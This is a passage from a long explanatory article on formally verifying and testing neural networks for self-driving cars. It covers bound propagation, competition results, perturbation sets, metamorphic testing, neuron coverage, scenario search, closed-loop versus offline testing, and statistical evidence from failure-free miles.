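The other remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. The first ReLU never receives a negative number here, so it equals x + 1. The second has a kink at zero, but its graph stays below the straight line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

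y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

y ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α

The first line proves the property without splitting. The second shows why the choice of slope matters, because α = 0 gives an upper bound of 2 and α = 1 gives 1, the true maximum.

This technique is called linear bound propagation. An algorithm called CROWN applies it layer by layer, and a refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. In a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer, so tools combine linear bounds with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they have proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. A tool can split the range of an input or split on whether a particular ReLU receives a positive or a negative number. In the example, the split at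 x = 0 does both.

### Why exact answers can take so long

With each ReLU fixed as either on (passing its input through) or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Probably no method can always avoid this explosion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cite the result that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. More exactly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. This means that a proposed on-off pattern is quick to check, and that a fast general method would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast method is known.

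A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why verifying a network can be hard. The puzzle lists conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose yes or no for each variable so that every condition holds. In the network version, each variable is an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning yes. For the example condition, the network computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. It also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which excludes fractions because it is zero only when a is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these terms zero solves the puzzle, so a method that always verified such networks quickly could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

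NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex, a complete tool from 2017, handled the linear parts of a network with a standard optimisation algorithm and split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Its developers tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

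### What the tools solved in 2026

The competition gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It runs bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

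The results of α,β-CROWN on eight of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Network | Inputs in each question | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 weights | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
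| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | Small changes to one photograph | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | Changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units in every pixel | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | Input of 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to one image | 300 s on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom indoor camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights | Tiny camera movements | 210 s on average | 93 | 6 | 1 |
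| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million weights | Ranges of 5 numbers | 1,030 s on average | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million weights | Changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. No questions about the largest network here remain open, partly because some of those questions concern a single pixel. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, yet 77 of the 200 questions about them remain open. Transformers contain more kinds of curved functions, which are harder to bound with straight lines. The makers of several benchmarks also removed the easy questions, so 94 per cent does not measure how often a tool would reach an answer for ordinary images. Even so, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551 questions, so almost half the set needs no advanced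 method.

Carmakers rarely publish the size of their networks. Common YOLO detectors have between a few million and several tens of millions of weights and usually take images 640 pixels wide. Alpamayo, an open driving model from Nvidia, has about 10 billion weights, roughly 70 times as many as VGG16. Sasaki and colleagues still say that these methods cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

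The tools can also be wrong. The judges marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions. The benchmark's makers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so it would hardly expose a tool that wrongly declared everything proved.

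Rounding is another problem. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools found 17 counterexamples. So on at least one question, α,β-CROWN reported a proof where another tool reported a counterexample. The rules allow both answers to score if the counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The chip in a car may also round differently from the tools. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

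### Detectors and sign readers

The YOLO benchmark is the closest of the regular benchmarks to a car's perception system. To make proofs feasible, its makers replaced the main part of an older detector, YOLOv2, with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 × 52 pixels. At 80 metres, the stop sign from Hawkins's example would be about a quarter of a pixel wide in an image of that size with a 90-degree field of view. The property to be proved is that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the image. The benchmark's description does not limit how far the box may shift or mention false alarms, so Hawkins's second and third requirements would need separate proofs.

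The traffic-sign networks did much worse. Their weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, which suits small, low-power chips. The two better networks recognise 95 and 96 per cent of the German test images correctly, yet no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 questions, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. High accuracy on test images evidently does not guarantee that a network's answers stay the same when those images change slightly.

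*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) examined two six-layer networks on dashcam footage, one that detects objects and one that selects the car's action. It checked whether small changes to a frame could make the networks break common-sense rules that they had obeyed on the original frame. At the smallest of five sizes of change, 97 per cent of the test cases were robust. The share fell to 83 per cent at the third size, 6 per cent at the fourth and zero at the fifth. Some of this drop may come from loose bounds rather than real violations.

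Robust training can also make proofs easier, but it makes networks considerably less accurate. One set of networks in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 90 per cent accuracy. Two of the networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The one that could be proved robust on more images classified 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35 per cent of the images. For changes of up to 2/255, the corresponding figures were 84 and 66 per cent.

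### The missing formula for a pedestrian

Every proof needs an exact description of X, the set of inputs it covers. For perception, this is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Nobody can write a formula for "every image containing a pedestrian". Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would not be needed.

Researchers therefore usually start from a known image x₀ and let every pixel vary independently by up to a small amount ε. This set is easy to define, but it poorly represents how images change on the road. If the camera turns just enough to move the edge of a white sign by one pixel, a pixel at that edge can go from nearly black to nearly white, a change far larger than an ε of 8/255 allows. Raising ε does not help much. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set large enough to include a night-time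 version of a daytime image also includes images no camera could produce. A network may fail on those images without being dangerous.

Such proofs also apply only to the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. Proofs for 10,000 photographs of pedestrians do not cover the next pedestrian the car meets. The property proved is normally that the output stays the same, so a network that confidently misses a pedestrian in x₀ can be proved robust because it also misses the pedestrian in every neighbouring image. Requiring the output to match the image's label solves this only if the label is right.

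### Every strength of fog between two pictures

Ghalan and colleagues varied the weather instead of individual pixels. They trained four small networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator, two on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car was alone on the road and travelled at a constant 20 miles per hour.

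At each of many positions p along the route, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in the full disturbance, then defined every mixture of the two:

x_p(s) = x_p^clear + s (x_p^cond − x_p^clear), with s between 0 and 1

The set now has one unknown, s, instead of thousands. They cut its range into 16 pieces, used CROWN to bound the steering on each piece, and took the largest deviation from what the same network does in clear weather. To judge how much deviation is safe, they used a simple model of the car's motion. A steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by

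y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

The car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. With T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error is about 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues compared this with the average deviation over the lap. Each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Excluding clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition, the calculations agreed with simulated drives in ten of twelve cases. The six highway cases are weak evidence because the value of T came from drives on that road, although the verdicts there hold for a fairly wide range of T. On the arterial, with the same T, four of six cases agreed. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network was not certified, because the calculation allows fog or darkness to change in the worst possible way from one position to the next. Those two errors were cautious, but in the only arterial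 case where the network was certified, in low sun, the car came within a rounding error of leaving its lane.

The most striking claim is that the method found failures between the test cases. For the network trained in clear weather on the arterial, the deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog but reached 1.01 at strength s = 0.41. In low sun it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. These intermediate peaks cannot explain why the car left its lane in both conditions, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do, because the drives took place at full strength, where the calculated deviation was well within the tolerance. More likely, the average deviation does not capture whatever made the car leave its lane. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths to see whether it fails there.

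Averaging is the weakest part of the method. The arterial calculation uses 133 positions spaced about 1.6 seconds of driving apart. If the steering error were ten times the tolerance at 13 consecutive positions and zero at the rest, the average would be 0.98 of the tolerance and the network would pass, although the car would leave its lane almost at once. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to judge each network by its worst frame, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds at a time would be a sensible compromise.

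The mixtures also differ from real fog. If full fog leaves 1 per cent of a distant car's contrast, fog half as dense would leave 10 per cent, because contrast falls exponentially with density. An equal mixture of the clear and foggy pictures leaves about 50 per cent. Using a formula for fog does not necessarily solve this. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula that reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

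### Camera movements and generated images

Geometric changes are easier to define than weather, because the laws of perspective determine their effect on the image. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel can vary as a camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 questions, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign, changes when the camera views it from a different angle. All such proofs assume that the rest of the scene stays the same.

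Another approach is to put a generative model of the camera in front of the network. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools treat the two as one large network with only five inputs and check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best tools proved that it does in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

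This is closer to a useful requirement than one about pixel changes, because it concerns whether the distance is correct, not just whether the output stays the same. However, it depends on the generator producing every view that matters, which nobody can prove for the same reason that nobody can write the formula for a pedestrian. In this benchmark, the pictures are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the network that estimates the distance was trained together with the generator, so it may work better on generated pictures than on real ones. Counterexamples also need checking, because the fault may be in the picture rather than the network.

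### Proofs that include the car's motion

Specifying what a network must do is easier when it receives a few measurements instead of an image. Engineers can state, for example, that ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For a network that controls a car's speed, they can also prove a property of the car's motion over time. A verification tool starts with a range of positions and speeds, bounds the network's commands, uses the equations of motion to bound where the cars can be at the next control step, and repeats. The bounds loosen at every step, which makes properties of longer journeys harder to prove.

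Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 such problems, and all four proved the one on adaptive cruise control, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a command every tenth of a second. The car travels at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind a slightly faster one, which then slows at about 2 metres per second squared. The property is that for five seconds the gap stays above

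10 metres + 1.4 seconds × the following car's speed

This comes to about 52 metres. The scenario is an easy one, because by the benchmark's equations a car that held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds. The proof therefore mainly rules out a controller that speeds up when it should not. Emergency braking by the car in front would be a much harder test.

Three of the tools also proved that a simplified car controlled by a network with 500 neurons reaches its target position within ten seconds from anywhere in a starting area five centimetres across. On a robot navigation task, training the controller with sets of inputs made proofs much easier. The tool CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained this way. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, and the tools solved essentially the same problems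 as in 2025.

These proofs depend on the model of the system as well as on the network. Three tools proved that a controller updating its command 20 times a second brings a pendulum into its safe range. The fourth, immrax, modelled the same controller with continuous updates and found a violation. A model of a car has many more such details, including brake delays and tyre grip.

Trajectory predictors also take a few measurements, such as the positions and speeds of people nearby, but their correct output is hard to specify. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may cross or wait. Engineers could try to prove that a measurement error of ten centimetres never shifts the predicted path by more than half a metre, but a network that always predicts that the pedestrian will wait would also satisfy this property.

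Proofs about planners and controllers still assume that perception gives them correct inputs. If the detector misses a stationary lorry, the cruise controller receives the distance to a vehicle further ahead. It may keep a provably safe distance from that vehicle while driving into the lorry. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) called it unrealistic to expect that anyone will ever verify all parts of an autonomous system. They saw more promise in monitoring the system as it runs and in architectures that keep it safe when an unverified part fails. Such architectures can include a second channel simple enough to verify.

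## How do testers find a network's faults before it drives on the road?

Proofs cover fairly small networks and sets of inputs that people can specify. For everything else, developers run the network and look for inputs that make it fail. This testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Its value depends on how well testers choose inputs and whether they recognise wrong outputs.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

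Recognising a wrong output is easy when people have labelled the test images, as in Hawkins's stop-sign example. Testers who want to try a million new images, or a junction that exists only in a simulator, have no labels. They call any source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one for new inputs the oracle problem. A complete oracle for driving would have to give the correct action for every scene. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepTest* that writing one essentially means recreating the logic of a human driver.

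Testers therefore use partial oracles, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes several. One is an explicit safety property, such as "the car touches nothing", which works well in simulation because the software knows the position of every object. Another is differential testing, which gives the same input to several systems built for the same task. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to steering networks. If one network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. In one case, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, when the researchers darkened the image slightly. Differential testing can miss mistakes that all the networks share, which can happen when they are trained on similar data.

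Metamorphic testing needs only one network. Testers state how the output should change, or stay the same, when they change the input in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. Someone who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program's answers for 1.3 and −1.3 differ only in sign. Similarly, testers can add fog to a picture of a bend and run the driving network again. The bend has not moved, so the steering angle should be nearly the same.

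The difficulty is in the word "nearly". A strict limit flags harmless differences, and a loose one lets dangerous errors pass. Tian and colleagues settled on this condition:

(θ_human − θ_fog)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ_human is the angle that a human driver chose in the original scene, θ_fog is the network's angle for the foggy version, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The testers choose λ. Across three networks from a public competition, they flagged 9,018 foggy images with λ = 1, 4,448 with λ = 5 and 2,801 with λ = 10. One of the networks, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the images flagged with λ = 5.

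Even the middle setting is very tolerant. Angles are on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, and Rambo's MSE was 0.05, so λ = 5 accepts any error up to 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. The car in Ghalan and colleagues' simulations could tolerate an average error of about 0.84 degrees. The condition therefore flags only large errors and would miss many smaller ones that are still dangerous. It also compares the network's output in fog with the human's angle, not with the network's output in clear weather, so it flags an image on which the network was already badly wrong even if the fog changed nothing. Tian and colleagues checked the reports for all types of image change by eye and judged 130 of 6,339 to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective.

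Another weakness is that Tian and colleagues made the fog with photo-editing filters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. *DeepRoad* uses a generative network to turn a clear scene into a rainy or snowy one, which looks more realistic. But the generator may also shift a lane edge while adding snow, which would change the correct steering angle. The assumption that weather should not change the steering angle also fails in fog so thick that the bend is invisible.

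### Counting neurons

Once testers have an oracle, they still have to decide which inputs to try and when to stop. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests have executed. This measure is useless for a network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input reached 100 per cent code coverage in most of the systems they tested.

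They proposed neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, in which the same test covers 67 per cent of them at t = 0 and 17 per cent at t = 0.75.

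Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that both raises neuron coverage and looks for disagreements between networks. It starts with an image on which several networks agree. It calculates how each pixel affects the networks' outputs and inactive neurons, then changes the image in small steps to make one network disagree with the others and to activate new neurons. Constraints keep the changes plausible, for example by allowing only changes in lighting. On 15 networks for tasks from driving to malware detection, the tool produced about one failing input per second on a laptop.

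The tool also searched directly for disagreements, so its success does not show that neuron coverage finds faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults reported in early work more likely came from such adversarial searches than from high coverage. High coverage can also require few inputs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated almost every neuron. But this varies between networks. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the same 100 images covered 97 per cent of the neurons in one part of Rambo but only 25 per cent of those in another network, Epoch.

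Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between neuron coverage and faults. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to mislead a network, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They varied the term's strength to produce 2,095 test sets with different coverage for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They then checked whether the sets with higher coverage misled the networks more often. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive link and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, with a negative link between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results. The experiment removes the main reason for using neuron coverage as a target, although it tested only adversarial examples and so does not directly show how well coverage predicts failures on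 ordinary rainy images.

Researchers have proposed many stricter criteria. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts a rule from aviation software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the adapted version, tests must show that a change in one group of neurons affects a group in the next layer. Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

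Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower NLC, so it lacks a basic property of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to judge when they have done enough.

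### Covering conditions instead

Testers can also measure how much of the range of driving conditions their tests have covered. Engineers who learn that no test combined snow with darkness know what to test next, which they would not know from learning that a particular neuron stayed inactive. Kim and colleagues mention a hybrid called Input Domain Coverage, in which a network learns the main features of the inputs and testers count the combinations of features they have tried. Kim and colleagues say this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

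There are too many combinations of driving conditions to test them all. Ten conditions with four levels each, such as four strengths of rain and four of glare, give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. An eleventh condition makes it about four million. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, described roads, weather, vehicles and surroundings with 32 attributes, which gave more than 2³² combinations. Each simulation took about half an hour, so running even 2³² of them on one computer would take roughly 245,000 years.

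Pairwise testing makes the task manageable by requiring only that, for any two conditions, every combination of their values occurs in some scenario. Each pair of the ten conditions has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. One scenario covers one combination for each of the 45 pairs, so testers need at least 16 scenarios, and around 30 are enough in practice. Ul Haq and colleagues needed 90 for their 32 attributes. The method works well if one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. But if the detector fails only when rain, low sun and a faded sign coincide, 30 scenarios can include at most 30 of the 64 combinations of those three conditions, so they may miss the failing one.

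Testing one example of a combination, such as a single drive on a wet night, also does not cover every case of it, and testers cannot check off a condition that is missing from their list. ISO 21448 takes account of this by sorting scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Developers following it are expected to look for unknown unsafe scenarios as well as test the known ones (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*).

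### Letting an optimiser look for trouble

Search-based testing spends the limited simulation time where failures seem most likely. Testers start with a scenario in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". They then give ranges for its parameters, and the computer looks for dangerous values within them:

1. The computer picks a batch of random values for the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the pedestrian's walking speed and the density of the fog.
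2. It simulates each scenario with the real driving software and records a danger score, for example the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.
3. An optimiser keeps the scenarios with the smallest gaps, changes their values slightly or mixes them, and simulates the new batch.
4. It repeats this until a car hits the pedestrian or the time runs out, and the testers then vary the failing scenario to find out which parameters matter.

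Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead, and the software needs half a second to react before braking at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops after about 21 metres, leaving a gap of 4 metres. If fog delays detection by another 0.4 seconds, the car travels an extra 5.6 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. Because the gap shrinks steadily as the delay grows, the optimiser can use it to search towards thicker fog before any collision occurs. A pass-or-fail result wouldn't provide this guidance, since it would be the same for every scenario short of the collision.

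Networks do not always give such a warning. In Ghalan and colleagues' calculations, the steering deviation in low sun was largest at an intermediate strength, so an optimiser that had tried only weak and full sun could have moved away from the worst case. A search can also lead to accidents that no driver could avoid. If the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead of the same car, the car will hit them even with perfect detection. Testers can filter out these cases by repeating the run with the pedestrian's true position fed straight to the planner, since a car that still crashes did not crash because of a perception fault.

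Hodge and colleagues cite an evolutionary search, which mutates and selects scenarios as described above. It found failures in obstacle avoidance that manual and random testing often missed. The number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately tests situations that may be very rare on the road.

### Scenarios from language models and learned simulators

Hodge and colleagues replaced the optimiser with language models that run on a laptop. One model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and writes a scenario. A second model critiques the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the revised scenario and returns measurements such as collisions and time-outs. The first model uses these to write either a variation on a scenario that caused trouble or a new scenario.

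In one study, a simulated indoor robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. Each method of generating scenarios produced 512 of them, and the robot attempted each one 50 times. It succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts when software placed the objects at random, and less often in scenarios from language models. Judging by the robot's reward, the typical language-model scenario was easier than a random one, but the hardest were much harder. In one, the robot had 89 collisions in 50 attempts. The text of that scenario describes it as a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, intended to reduce crashes, so the model's description was no guide to the difficulty.

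The comparison tested language models only against random placement, so it does not show whether they do better than an ordinary optimiser given the same feedback. Their likely advantage is that they can use requirements written in plain language, but they need detailed instructions. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the system, the model put obstacles on the robot's starting position.

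Another recent approach is to use a world model as the simulator. This is a network trained on recordings of driving that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's commands. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates video for several cameras and lets the user set the weather, the time of day and the positions of other vehicles. Such images can look more realistic than those from a conventional simulator, and nobody has to build each street by hand. However, a conventional simulator records the exact position of every pedestrian, while a world model may let a pedestrian fade out or change position between frames. Testers then face the oracle problem again, because a missed pedestrian could be due to an error in either network. A world model trained on ordinary driving was also trained on few crashes, which are what testers most want to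 simulate.

### Good on recorded images, poor at driving

Many of these methods test the network offline, on separate images. In closed-loop testing, the network's output moves the car, which changes the next image. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two for three steering networks in 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of conditions. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

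| Network | Passed offline | Of these, failed in the closed loop | Failed offline | Of these, failed in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 per cent of the scenarios, almost always because the network passed offline but failed in closed loop. In the two exceptions, both borderline, the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail. An offline failure therefore reliably predicted a closed-loop failure, but an offline pass was only weak evidence that the network would pass in closed loop. Autumn failed 84 per cent of all closed-loop scenarios and 75 per cent of those it had passed offline.

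Small errors add up in the closed loop, because each one moves the car sideways and the network has to continue from a position that may be rare in its training data. Offline, each image shows the road from where a correctly driven car would be, whatever the network did on the previous image. In one closed-loop scenario, the error was below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

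Some of the disagreement probably comes from a lenient pass mark. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees moves a car at 30 km/h about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, which is correct if the car travels in a straight line. If the front wheels stay turned by 2.5 degrees, the car follows a curve and moves about four metres sideways, according to the formula that Ghalan and colleagues used. A stricter offline limit would have caught more failures, but it would not have made the two tests equivalent, because the correlation between the offline error and the distance from the lane's centre was below 0.5 for all three networks, and that correlation does not depend on any pass mark. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes a similar result from an earlier study by other researchers, in which networks with comparable offline errors differed substantially in how well they drove.

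Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace simulation. The best rule they found predicted agreement between the two with a probability of no more than 71 per cent, too low to justify skipping the simulations. All three networks came from a 2016 competition and drove badly, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the problem of accumulating errors applies to any system that steers.

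### Simulated cars and real ones

Closed-loop tests mostly use simulators, so the failures they find might not happen on the road. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the networks' errors on real images and on similar simulated ones. The average errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other in 95.6 per cent of 92 comparisons for Autumn, 96.7 per cent for Komanda and only 66.3 per cent for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. That conclusion is generous, because 2.5 degrees is also the largest error allowed in the offline tests, and all the real images showed sunny weather.

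Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, went further and drove a real car, though a small one, on indoor tracks a few metres across. They tested an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. Each drove in a pure simulation, in a real car that received simulated sensor data, in a real car with virtual objects blended into its real sensor data (mixed reality), and in a fully real test. On an easy course, nothing failed in any version. The other courses gave these numbers of failed runs:

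| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation reported some failures that did not happen in reality and missed others that did. The end-to-end network probably failed on the simulated hard course because it had been trained only on real images, which differed from the simulated ones. The simulation of the unfamiliar room probably left out the background details that caused the network's errors in reality.

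Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular system's failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent further than the real one at the same throttle setting, and its left turns were much too tight. These differences in movement mattered less than the sensor data, which explains why using a real car with simulated sensors helped so little.

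These results come from a handful of runs, and the modular system's perception used a conventional clustering algorithm rather than a neural network. Full-size cars have better sensors, and their developers have better simulators, so the gap between simulated and real results may be smaller for them. Dismissing a fault because it appeared only in simulation would still be unwise, as would trusting a system because it showed no faults there. Mixed reality matched the real outcomes in every row, so it is a promising intermediate step for scenarios too dangerous to stage with real people.

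### After the fault is found

When programmers correct ordinary software, they run regression tests to check that what worked before still works. They can often trace which parts of the program depend on the changed line and repeat only the tests that use those parts. Testers can't narrow down the tests this way after retraining a network, because any of its weights may have changed. Repeating all of the more than 700 scenarios that Ul Haq and colleagues simulated would take around 350 hours on one computer after each retraining.

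Retraining a network can introduce new errors even when its average score improves. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 10,000 test signs, and after retraining it misses 150. Retraining may have fixed 50 cases and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 70. If the 70 new misses include stop signs that the old network always found, the new version could be more dangerous despite its better score. A regression test for a learned component therefore has to compare the two versions case by case. There will almost always be some new errors, so someone has to decide which are acceptable.

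Published results on retraining mostly report averages. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, and its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images. These averages do not show on how many images the error rose. They may also be too favourable, because Tian and colleagues split the altered images from one recording at random between training and test data.

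Retraining may also repair only some of a network's failures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, reports that retraining on failures from one test-generation method did not repair those found by another. Once a team adds a failing scenario to the training data, it can no longer use that scenario as independent evidence of a repair, because the network may have memorised it. To check whether the repair extends beyond that scenario, the team needs new ones close to it, with a different van, a different pedestrian and slightly thicker fog.

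## How much driving without failure is enough evidence?

To find out how often a vehicle fails, testers must drive it in the mix of conditions it will meet in service, rather than search for hard cases. They then count the failures and work out which failure rates they can rule out. If the test was short, they can rule out very little, even if they saw no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability λ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then

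(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

If λ is high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually reject every λ that would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a vehicle drives n miles without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about three failures per n miles, a result known as the rule of three. A vehicle with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without failure. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound.

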